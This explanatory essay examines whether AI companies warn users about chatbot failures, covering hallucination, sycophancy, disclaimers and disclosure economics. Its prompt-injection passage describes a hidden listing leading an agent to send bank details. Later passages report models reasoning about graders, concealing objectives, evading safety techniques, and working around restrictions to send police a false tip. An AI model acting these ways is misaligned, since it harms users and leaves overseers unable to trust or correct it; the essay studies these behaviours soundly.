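# Why AI companies would or would not warn users about their products' failure modes

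## The failures in question and what counts as a warning

AI chatbots are programs that people write or speak to in ordinary language. The best known are ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Gemini (Google), Claude (Anthropic) and Copilot (Microsoft). Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text which words are likely to come next. Many of these products now also work as agents, browsing websites, editing files, sending messages and making purchases for users.

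*AI Chatbots* (2026), a JCOTS study for the Virginia legislature, reports Pew survey findings that about half of American adults (2026) and 64% of American teenagers (2025) use chatbots. A quarter of adults and 28% of teenagers use them almost daily. One in seven adults uses them for companionship or emotional support.

Chatbots have failure modes, which are recurring ways of going wrong rather than single accidents. The companies that make chatbots test them and can study real conversations, so they know more about these failures than users do. Warning users might earn a company trust or reduce its sales, and might protect it in court or give evidence to people suing it. Which effect is stronger depends partly on the failure and partly on the form of the warning.

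### Hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent, plausible statement by an AI model that is false or that its source does not support. When the British consumer group Which? asked chatbots travel questions, Copilot answered that a passenger whose flight is delayed or cancelled always has a right to a full refund, which overstates the law. ChatGPT answered that travel insurance is compulsory for visits to the Schengen area, Europe's passport-free zone, but only people who travel on a visa must have it. A reader who did not know the rules would have had little reason to doubt either answer.

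*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such errors to two stages of a model's training. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some of that text follows patterns, as spelling does, but a stranger's birthday follows none. When asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

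The proof goes by way of an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can serve as the sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Kalai and colleagues then show that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is the share of statements the sorter misclassifies when half are true examples and half are random errors. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible false ones. This ratio is tiny for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the text it learned from, and it is usually small after pretraining. So when the sorter can't reliably tell true statements from false ones, the model must produce falsehoods at a high rate.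 For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product, because a model can decline to answer. Later training could teach it to do so, and here the scoring of tests gets in the way. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a birthday has one chance in 365 of earning the point, and an honest blank has none. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, compares two of the company's models on a set of short factual questions:

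| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

When only right answers count, o4-mini scores higher than the other model, despite making nearly three times as many false statements. Most of the people who proposed this explanation work at OpenAI, and they place much of the blame on whoever writes the tests, but companies choose which scores to advertise. Whoever is at fault, a company that trains its model to admit ignorance risks ranking lower.

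Hallucination rates have come down. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall that the independent tester Artificial Analysis revised in October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. The rate is wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not get right, rather than of all questions. A model that answers 60 questions in 100 correctly and has a rate of 11% gives a false answer to four or five of the other 40, and a partial answer or none to the rest.

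Figures from ordinary use are rarer. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking responses and 11.6% of gpt-5-main responses contained at least one major false claim, compared with 22.0% for the older o3 and 20.6% for the older GPT-4o. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are better evidence of the trend than of how often users encounter such errors today.

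### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something its maker trained it to refuse. A teenager who talks a chatbot into explaining how to make something dangerous has jailbroken it. Prompt injection is instead an attack on the user, in which somebody hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads and the agent follows them against the user's wishes. For example, a person might ask an agent to compare holiday flats, and one listing might contain hidden text that leads the agent to send the person's bank details to a stranger.

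OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report for a model released in September, reports a current measurement of prompt injection. The security company Gray Swan ran 1,810 selected attacks with goals such as stealing data, destroying data and making unauthorized payments. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers had designed these inputs to work, so the figure does not measure how often ordinary tasks go wrong.

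AI companies plan for some attacks to succeed, because attackers choose the input and can try again, and because a language model receives both instructions and other content as text, with no hard barrier between them. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of injections hidden in third-party content. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would have about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 tries, and about an 88% chance in a thousand. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures show only that repeated attempts make success more likely. OpenAI therefore treats the model's resistance to jailbreaks as one layer of protection. It also uses separate programs to screen for harmful requests and monitors agents after release.

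### Persona instability

Companies train a model to keep to a certain character, usually that of a helpful and honest assistant. Persona instability is a departure from that character, either within a long conversation or after an update. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he wants to put his savings into a friend's restaurant, and it lists the risks. He argues for an hour without adding any new facts, and by the end the chatbot is calling the plan inspired. University of Arizona News' *Study* describes research that tested seven models for this kind of giving in to misinformed arguments and found limits that one-off questions can miss.

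Anthropic's researchers have looked for the cause inside the network. Their work on "persona vectors" (2025) identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery. Later work on an "assistant axis" (2026) found that some kinds of long conversation, including emotional ones, tend to move a model away from its trained role.

Researchers have mainly measured flattery, which they call sycophancy. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found mean scores of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0, with higher scores meaning more flattery. So the first update made the fault worse, and the second reversed most of the increase. The rise was statistically solid but modest on average. A randomly chosen Gemini 2.5 answer outscored a Gemini 2.0 answer 19 percentage points more often than the reverse. The rise was larger for some categories of question and some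 versions of the model.

A flattering chatbot is a nuisance for most people but may be much worse for a few. JCOTS notes that the New York Times documented more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbot use within a year, including delusions that grew as the conversation went on. JCOTS also cautions that there is little evidence yet that particular design features cause such harm at the population level. A company deciding whether to warn users about this failure would be dealing with a harm that is rare, severe and poorly understood.

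### General warnings, specific warnings and disclaimers

Take a travel company that offers its customers a chatbot built on another firm's model. It could post any of the following notices beside the text box. (The product and its figures are invented.)

- General warning: "This assistant can make mistakes. Please check important information."
- Specific warning: "This assistant is often wrong about refunds for delayed flights. In our October tests it misstated the amount or the deadline in 1 answer out of 8. Check both with the airline before you claim."
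- Disclaimer: "Answers are for information only. The company gives no warranty of accuracy and accepts no liability for loss arising from their use."

A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it gives customers no reason to check one and trust another. It exists to protect the company legally, whether or not customers learn anything from it. A specific warning describes the failure, when it occurs and how often. It is also far more trouble for the company, which has to run the test, show customers an unflattering failure rate and update it when the model changes.

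*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on chatbot users, points out that a notice meant to make users careful may also serve to reduce an organization's liability, though the protection appears limited. The review also distinguishes reminders that errors are possible from information about where a system tends to fail, and finds weaker evidence for the reminders. The wording alone therefore does not settle whether a notice counts as a warning. A better test is whether a customer who reads it could do anything differently as a result. "Please check important information" barely passes. It does not specify which information to check, and most people ask a chatbot because they do not know the answer.

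### How AI differs from a drug or a cigarette

Medicines and tobacco have long carried warnings, and much of the argument about AI draws on that history. The comparison is useful, but chatbots are harder to label.

A chatbot's failure rate depends on the question. Randall's *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026) reports research in which major models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases. That is many times the rate of major errors in OpenAI's sample of everyday traffic, although the two studies count different things. *PhantomBench* (2026) summarizes research finding that models are more likely to fabricate when a topic is rarer in their training text. This is a particular worry in medicine and law, where rare terms are common and users lack the expertise to notice fabrications. Language and place also matter. Stanford HAI's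 *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* found weaker performance on news in Hindi and a general reliance on English-language sources. Fact-checkers at the British charity Full Fact repeatedly put 22 questions to leading chatbots over ten weeks. Their *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* records many accurate answers, but also cases where chatbots presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations.

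A drug's risks also vary from patient to patient, but doctors can sort patients by age, pregnancy or kidney function, and those categories stay the same from year to year. Nobody has a comparable list of all the questions people ask a chatbot.

The rate also changes when the maker updates the model, unlike a cigarette's effect on the lungs. It usually improves but sometimes worsens. Anthropic reported marked improvement in hallucination and sycophancy from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, with minor regressions elsewhere. In Anthropic's tests, the later Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. According to Gubailovsky's Russian news report, *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more*, a Stanford study found that nearly half of the weaknesses researchers had described in language models disappeared,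 on average 16 months after the first paper about them, while three grew worse, including flattery. As the model changes, a specific warning can therefore become too harsh, so that users learn to ignore it, or too mild, so that it falsely reassures them.

The developer may also not know how often its product fails. JCOTS explains that developers cannot predict how a chatbot will answer a given prompt because its output is probabilistic. They can only test samples, which are often chosen to be hard, so the results do not give a failure rate for ordinary use. Test results can also be wrong. OpenAI had to correct Astra's published scores on a health test 19 days after release because it had set up the evaluation incorrectly. It also revised the system card to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. One reason is that a model's reasoning sometimes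 addresses how graders will score it, so it may behave differently outside the test.

A company that cannot give one accurate failure rate for its whole product may still know that its chatbot is poor at tax law or grows more flattering in long conversations. OpenAI, for example, tests new models on real ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error, a resource that no outside researcher can match. Because a company decides which tests to run, what it fails to find out is partly its own choice.

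### Four positions

There are four competing views on when a company will tell users what it knows. The first is that competition encourages warnings, because customers come to read silence as bad news, so companies with good records disclose them and the others have to follow. The second is that competition suppresses warnings, because a company that admits its product's faults while its rivals keep quiet loses customers to products that may be no better. The third is that companies warn because of liability, when courts and legislatures make silence cost more than disclosure. The fourth is that warning users is the wrong remedy, because people seldom act on warnings and companies would do more good by fixing the product or informing people who can fix it.

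## What companies now tell users, experts and investors

AI companies disclose a good deal about their products' faults, but how much a person learns depends on where they look. A ChatGPT user sees one short line under the text box. An engineer who opens a model's system card finds failure rates and descriptions of the tests. A prospective buyer of Anthropic shares gets a novel-length list of dangers. Each of the four positions has to explain this pattern.

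### The line under the text box

The notices users see in the product itself are the shortest. The blog post *AI Disclaimers* (2024) recorded their wording in June of that year. ChatGPT's was "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Claude's was almost the same. Google gave slightly more detail, warning that Gemini "may display inaccurate info, including about people". Perplexity, an AI search service, and Cohere, which sells models to businesses, had no explicit notice.

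Google has since tried a bigger notice on another product, AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in its search results. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025), the summaries carried a small "Check important info" notice in April. By November, Google was testing a much larger version that suggested checking in multiple places and had a button for learning more. The larger notice is harder to miss, but it still didn't name any kind of question the summaries tend to get wrong.

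In 2023 ChatGPT's footer warned that it "may produce inaccurate information". The programmer Simon Willison called this a massive understatement. ChatGPT had made up a court case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and then replied that it had double-checked and that the case was in two legal databases. It had no access to either. Checking information is sound advice, but a person who checks by asking the chatbot again may get another false answer. Willison thought that no single sentence could prepare people for this, and proposed tips within the conversation.

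Notices that AI can make mistakes tell most people something they already know. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, 70% of whom said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Most also believed that it at least sometimes gets facts wrong and makes up things that don't exist. Participants disliked general warnings and responded better to guidance on checking results. Three of the five researchers work at Google, so at least one company that uses such notices has evidence from its own staff that they tell people little new.

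### Caveats inside the answers

A chatbot can also put a warning in the answer itself and fit it to the question. Researchers have studied this mostly for health. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 health questions of the kind people type into search engines to 17 language models released between 2022 and 2025. They also asked 14 models that can read images to interpret 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin conditions. They submitted each question and image three times, then counted the answers in which the model said it was not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice.

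The share of answers to the written questions that included such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for the 2024 models and 0.97% for the 2025 models. Two of the four 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, included none.

The 2022 baseline is weak because it rests on one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about the safety of medicines. Measured from 2023, which has three models, the disclaimer rate still fell by more than nine-tenths. The figures for images are less reliable. Sharma and colleagues report a drop from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but also found that Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2025 model, gave disclaimers for 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin images. A simple average of their results for the four 2025 models is about 10%.

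The difference in what the two studies counted matters more than either problem. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, because it does not describe the model's limits. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) did count it in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. They gave four models 227 real messages from patients with undiagnosed symptoms, and 97% of the 908 answers recommended a medical professional. The recommendations were more pressing in more urgent cases. Grok 3, which was tested in both studies, never gave a disclaimer on the written questions in the first, but recommended seeing a professional, sometimes urgently, in 89% of its answers in the second.

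Chatbots still send people to doctors, but many have stopped describing their own limits. A researcher quoted in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* says this may be a way to win trust. The statement "I am not qualified to give medical advice" warns users about the chatbot, though in general terms. "See a doctor about that mole" is only advice about the mole, which a dermatologist might also give over the phone.

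A much larger count from November 2026 shows the same split. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) used three versions of each of 19 mental-health cases, written in the voices of a clinician, a family member and the person affected, and collected 35,055 answers from 41 models. Of those answers, 85% recommended seeing a professional and 11% included a disclaimer. Another language model counted the recommendations and disclaimers. Human coders who checked a sample agreed with it fairly well on disclaimers but found fewer recommendations to see a professional. The table shows the results for one recent model from each of four companies when the person affected was asking.

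| Model | Advised seeing a professional | Stated it was not a doctor or not qualified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 99% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 93% | 1% |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 100% | 40% |

Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus included a disclaimer in 91% of its answers, while 21 of the 41 models did so in fewer than 2%, so there is no technical barrier to adding one. Flathers and colleagues see no clear pattern across companies or generations, but Google's rates dropped sharply after Gemini 2.5. When the person affected asked the question, the three Gemini 2.5 models included disclaimers in 30% to 62% of answers, and Google's four later models did so in 1% to 4%.

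These percentages all depend heavily on the questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave disclaimers in four-fifths of its mental-health answers in the study by Sharma and colleagues, but to only 12% of the patients in *Curbside Chatbots*. Results differ even more when the questions include images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested chatbots on hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy and found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers. Sharma and colleagues found none when they tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o on mammograms. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested models on low back pain and found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions, but in only 28% of answers to questions with images. Three leading models, including ChatGPT 5 Plus, gave none with images.

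Sharma, Reis, Flathers and their colleagues also accessed the models through developer interfaces. A company can give the model in its consumer app hidden instructions to add or omit caveats, so a ChatGPT user may see more or fewer caveats than these studies found.

### Terms of use

Companies are blunter in their terms of use. In early 2024, OpenAI's terms warned users that output might be inaccurate and asked them not to rely on it as their only source of facts or as a substitute for an expert, according to *Natural language processing in the era of large language models*. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, a 2026 survey of such terms, quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that output may not "accurately reflect real people, places, or facts". Anthropic states in capital letters that people use its services "solely at your own risk". xAI is the most explicit about the kind of failure.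 Its terms, which TechSpot quotes, list "hallucinations" and offensive output.

These terms cover more kinds of failure than a footer does, but they are mainly disclaimers. They give no failure rates and seldom identify the questions likely to produce errors. Google came closer to identifying them when it told people not to rely on Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini, for medical, legal or financial advice.

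Meta wrote its disclaimer for Llama 2 for firms that could build the model into their own products. It warned them that nobody could predict the model's output in advance, and asked them to run safety tests suited to their own applications. If a travel company built its chatbot on such a model, its customers would learn of a weakness only if the company had looked for it and told them what it found.

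In its Copilot terms effective October 24, 2025, Microsoft (2025) warned that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and advised users not to rely on it for anything important. Microsoft also added terms for shopping and Copilot Actions to the same document. Meanwhile, it was promoting Copilot as a tool for work and building it into Windows.

The clause drew attention in the spring of 2026, when users posted it on social media. ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today* reports that a Microsoft spokesperson called it "legacy language" from Copilot's early days as a search companion and promised to change it in the next update. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the 2023 terms said the services were "for entertainment purposes" but did not contain the stronger sentence ending in "only". That sentence was in the October 2025 version,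 which Microsoft said in its summary it had rewritten to be clearer and simpler.

Collab365's *Microsoft drops entertainment warning from Copilot terms of service* (2026) dates the promise to April 6. The article describes a revision still under way, although its headline suggests that the clause has gone, so it does not show whether Microsoft kept the promise. Microsoft intended to keep the warnings that Copilot can make mistakes and that people use it at their own risk. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, lists under Copilot a set of Microsoft terms updated in May 2026. These terms contain a milder warning about AI features: "don't rely on it exclusively and use your own judgment".

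Microsoft had some version of an extremely strong warning in force for more than two years, but hardly anyone remarked on it, so few users can have learned anything from it. After people began to read it, the company decided that the wording was out of date.

### Help pages and system cards

Companies are more informative on pages that users have to look for. A forum post, *Misinformation alerts from creators of AI chatbots*, collects several examples. In a support note on Copilot, Microsoft explains that the chatbot may misrepresent a web page even when the page is reliable. This is useful because many people would stop checking once they saw a link to a respectable source. On its research page for GPT-4, a model from 2023, OpenAI acknowledged that the model could be "overly gullible in accepting obvious false statements from a user". It also warned that GPT-4 could be confidently wrong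 and fail to double-check its work where a mistake was likely.

The measurements are in the system cards and research reports. The next table compares some of OpenAI's published findings with the line that ChatGPT's users saw in June 2024.

| Failure | What OpenAI has published for experts | What the line under the text box covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | At least one major false claim in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's answers in everyday use, with web browsing on (a 2025 model) | "ChatGPT can make mistakes" |
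| Prompt injection | An estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds in a given scenario, using selected attacks on GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Nothing |
| Change of character | GPT-6 Astra's reasoning sometimes addresses how graders will score it, so it may behave differently outside tests | Nothing |

Reluctance explains only part of the gap, since a rate can also mislead users. Someone who saw the 8.5% figure under a text box, without knowing that it comes from selected attacks, might conclude that one task in twelve ends in theft. But a specific warning doesn't always need a rate. When people give an agent access to their email, OpenAI could tell them that a stranger's message may contain instructions the agent will follow. This warning would fit in two lines and help users take precautions, such as keeping the agent out of their bank account while it reads their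 email.

### Anthropic's prospectus

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). US law requires such a filing to set out the risks to investors. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the risks take up 93 of the 335 pages. The risk section for SpaceX, a rival that now owns xAI, ran to 38 pages. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) puts Anthropic's section at about 30% of the text. By comparison, the notice that users saw under Claude's text box in June 2024 was seven words long.

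The most widely reported passage in Anthropic's SEC filing concerns "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but others directly address everyday failures. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards against misuse and misbehavior are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026).

Anthropic discloses more about the character of its models in its S-1 than any footer does. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company admits its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behavior. Anthropic therefore expects that it may become less able to measure how well the models keep to their intended aims. Claude also writes a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly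 does its research, including safety research. If Claude misbehaves in this work, it could introduce weaknesses into later models and the products customers use.

Anthropic's prospectus describes each danger as a possible harm to the company's own business, so it has no obvious place for a fault that harms only users. Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, found that it mentions overreliance, the habit of acting on AI answers without checking them, once and in passing. It does not mention the loss of skill among people who rely on AI. These risks may matter more to users than most of what fills the 93 pages. Chakravorti suggests that Anthropic publish a second document on the risks to everybody else. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests with those of the people its conduct affects.

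Anthropic also treats being frank with the public as a risk to shareholders. It warns investors that its own public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation".

### Disclosures after the event

Companies sometimes explain a failure after it happens, and these explanations can be far more specific than anything users saw beforehand. Three of them differ mainly in how long the company took to explain the failure and who noticed it.

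On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users so heavily that many complained within days. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28, gave a short explanation on April 29 and published a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2. In the longer one, it acknowledged that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behavior was slightly off. But the company's release checks included no specific test for flattery, and its other tests and a trial with users had gone well, so it released the update.

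OpenAI gave a full public account within a week, which is quick but was still too late for anyone who had asked the flattering version about quitting a job or stopping a medicine. Testers had doubts before the release. OpenAI promised to explain known limitations with later updates, including minor ones, in effect promising to warn users before problems occur.

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many of its users are in mental distress. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so the percentages correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The estimates count users in distress whether or not the chatbot contributed to it.

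Another result in the same post does concern the product. In a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an earlier version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 77% of the time, and the updated version did so 91% of the time. OpenAI published the lower score when it had a higher one to report with it. The delay is hard to measure because, although ChatGPT had been public for nearly three years, a company can count such conversations only after it decides to look for them.

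Anthropic's delay is the longest for which the dates of both the incident and the disclosure are firm. On July 18, 2026, one of its models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, according to ABC News. Anthropic published its account twelve weeks later, on October 9, in a report on unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most of these cases, the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

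The police had marked the tip as spam. Even so, they called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it unacceptable, Fortune wrote that October. A footer could not have helped the police, because they were not using Claude and could not have known that it was using their website.

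## The case that competition makes companies warn

On the most hopeful view, companies will disclose their products' faults without a law forcing them to, because customers assume the worst about a company that says nothing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the idea with boxes of apples. A box might hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can print it on the box, print something vaguer or print nothing, but can't lie. A buyer who sees a blank box should conclude that it is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have earned more by printing "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" must mean exactly six. The seller can foresee this, and so prints the true number. Economists call this unraveling.

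Sellers unsurprisingly disclose their quality when many of them compete, since a good seller can always set itself apart from bad ones by showing proof. Grossman's more surprising finding was that unraveling also makes a monopolist disclose, even one that will never deal with the customer again.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who knows several facts about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misstate them. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that the salesman is hiding only bad news, so the salesman gains nothing by hiding it. If chatbot customers behaved like this, a company whose model gave false answers 5% of the time would publish the figure so that nobody assumed 50%. A rival at 10% would then have to publish too, and so on down to the worst company.

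### A worked example

Suppose that chatbots' reliability scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that buyers pay what they expect to get, so a chatbot they believe to be a 60 sells for 60. Publishing a score that buyers will believe costs 5. (These numbers are invented.)

At first every company is silent. Buyers expect the average, 50, and pay 50. A company with a score of 80 can publish it, charge 80 and keep 75, so it does, and so does every other company above 55. The companies that are still silent now average 27.5, and buyers lower their offers to match. That makes publishing worthwhile for every company above 32.5, which pulls down the average of the silent ones again. The process stops at a company that earns the same either way. If its score is q, it keeps q − 5 by publishing. By staying silent it gets the average of all the scores from 0 to q, which is q/2:

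q − 5 = q/2, so q = 10

Only companies below 10 stay silent. But this assumes that every buyer draws the right conclusion from silence. Suppose instead that half of them think it means nothing and expect a silent company's chatbot to be average, at 50. If the price settles midway between what the two groups would pay, a silent company gets half of q/2 plus half of 50:

q − 5 = q/4 + 25, so q = 40

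Now every company whose chatbot scores below 40 stays silent. These chatbots score 20 on average but sell for 35, which is more than any of the companies would keep by publishing. The next table shows the score below which companies stay silent under other assumptions.

| Buyers who take silence to mean average quality | Publishing is free | Publishing costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 |
| Half | 33 | 40 |
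| All | 50 | 55 |

In this example, trusting buyers do far more to keep companies quiet than the cost of publishing does. If half the buyers were trusting, a third of companies would stay silent even if publishing were free. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014) similarly conclude in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* that a monopolist is less likely to disclose its product's drawbacks when more customers don't know that it may have any.

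Unraveling therefore needs four conditions:

- Somebody can verify what companies claim.
- Disclosure is cheap, including the work of explaining it.
- Buyers notice silence and treat it as bad news.
- The company knows how good its own product is.

### How people respond to silence

Researchers have studied how buyers respond to silence in the laboratory and in real markets. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which a "sender" held private information and chose whether to show it to a "receiver", who then had to act. Senders showed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't skeptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least without repeated feedback. The senders who kept quiet accurately predicted, on average, how receivers would act, so their silence was a sensible choice.

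People can learn to distrust a company's silence about its chatbot's flaws if they soon discover those flaws. But a person who gets a wrong answer about tax may not find out for a year, or ever.

Film studios provide a test with real money at stake. They usually show films to critics before release but sometimes hold one back. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) covers all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American theaters from 2000 to 2009. Studios had withheld 163 of them from critics, who eventually rated those about 32 points lower than the rest, on average, on a 100-point scale. A missing review was a sign of a worse film, so skeptical audiences should have stayed away.

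Audiences didn't treat a studio's decision to withhold a film from critics as a sign of poor quality. Withheld films took roughly 20% to 30% more at the American box office than reviewed films of similar quality, budget and advertising. Viewers also gave them lower ratings than the critics' scores would predict, which suggests disappointment. There is no sign that audiences learned over time, as the extra revenue was small and statistically uncertain up to 2005 and larger from 2006. Studios withheld about 6% of films in the earlier period and 18% in the later one.

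Brown and colleagues caution that they have no evidence of cause and effect. Studios may withhold from critics the films that lose least by going unreviewed, and horror and suspense films were overrepresented among those withheld. The same three researchers estimated the premium at 10% to 30% in an earlier paper, *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), with a similar caveat. Even so, the evidence suggests that a seller can keep quiet for years without customers catching on.

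The results for restaurants are more encouraging. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. Within weeks the county voted to introduce hygiene grade cards, and in January 1998 inspectors began issuing one to each restaurant they visited. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card, while others left the choice to owners at first.

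Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 of these restaurants. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in 5% more revenue than a B on average, and the cards raised hygiene scores by about 5%. Scores improved almost as much where display was voluntary as where it was compulsory, as we would expect from unraveling. But owners in the voluntary cities may have been preparing for display to become compulsory. By the end of 1998, cities with 80% of the restaurants had made it so.

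A third finding from Los Angeles, a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness, has not held up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before Los Angeles introduced the cards. It also showed that the original method produced the same apparent benefit in neighboring counties that had not changed their grading. In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion but reported that the decline was not significant when they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on hygiene scores and revenue, which matter more here.

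Maricopa County in Arizona adopted voluntary grade cards for restaurants in 2011. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that restaurants posted a grade online after only 58% of later inspections. Restaurants with worse results generally posted less often, as the theory predicts. But the best A restaurants posted less often than the weaker A restaurants, perhaps because they felt no need to prove themselves. So even a diner who noticed a missing grade could not be sure that the restaurant had done badly.

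### Business customers and consumers

The four conditions hold much better for a company that buys access to a model than for a person who opens an app. A bank choosing a model to help answer customers' letters, for example, can run a few thousand old letters through several models and count the mistakes. It can also send each supplier the same list of questions, so that a missing answer stands out, and its engineers can read a system card. A supplier that wouldn't give a prompt-injection rate would struggle to explain why.

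Consumers can do little to check an AI company's claims about its product. Grossman contrasted a diamond's weight, which is easy to check, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer specialist in the world, which is too vague to check. "Our most reliable model yet" is also too vague. A failure rate on a named test is closer to the diamond's weight, but consumers have no practical way to run the test, and the company chose which test to report.

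Companies can easily disclose failure figures they already have, but explaining them is harder. In Grossman's example, a doctor could prove a contribution to ulcer research only by giving the patient years of medical training. AI companies face a milder version of this problem with figures such as prompt-injection rates, which a security engineer can interpret but a consumer could easily misread.

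Silence is also hard for consumers to notice. A person who has never heard of prompt injection won't wonder why a company hasn't published how often these attacks succeed. Milgrom's result requires a buyer who can tell when the salesman is holding something back. He also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts, and found that the salesman then reports the most favorable ones. A skeptical buyer assumes the unreported facts are no better than the worst one reported, but a trusting buyer who sees five excellent test scores in a launch announcement may take them as typical.

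Even the company may not know whether its product has a particular fault. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery when it released the GPT-4o update in April 2025, so it had no flattery score to hide. Once customers realize that a company may not have tested for a fault, its silence becomes weaker evidence that the fault exists. The company then has a reason not to test, because a bad result would give it something to conceal. This affects business customers too, although a large one can run the missing test itself.

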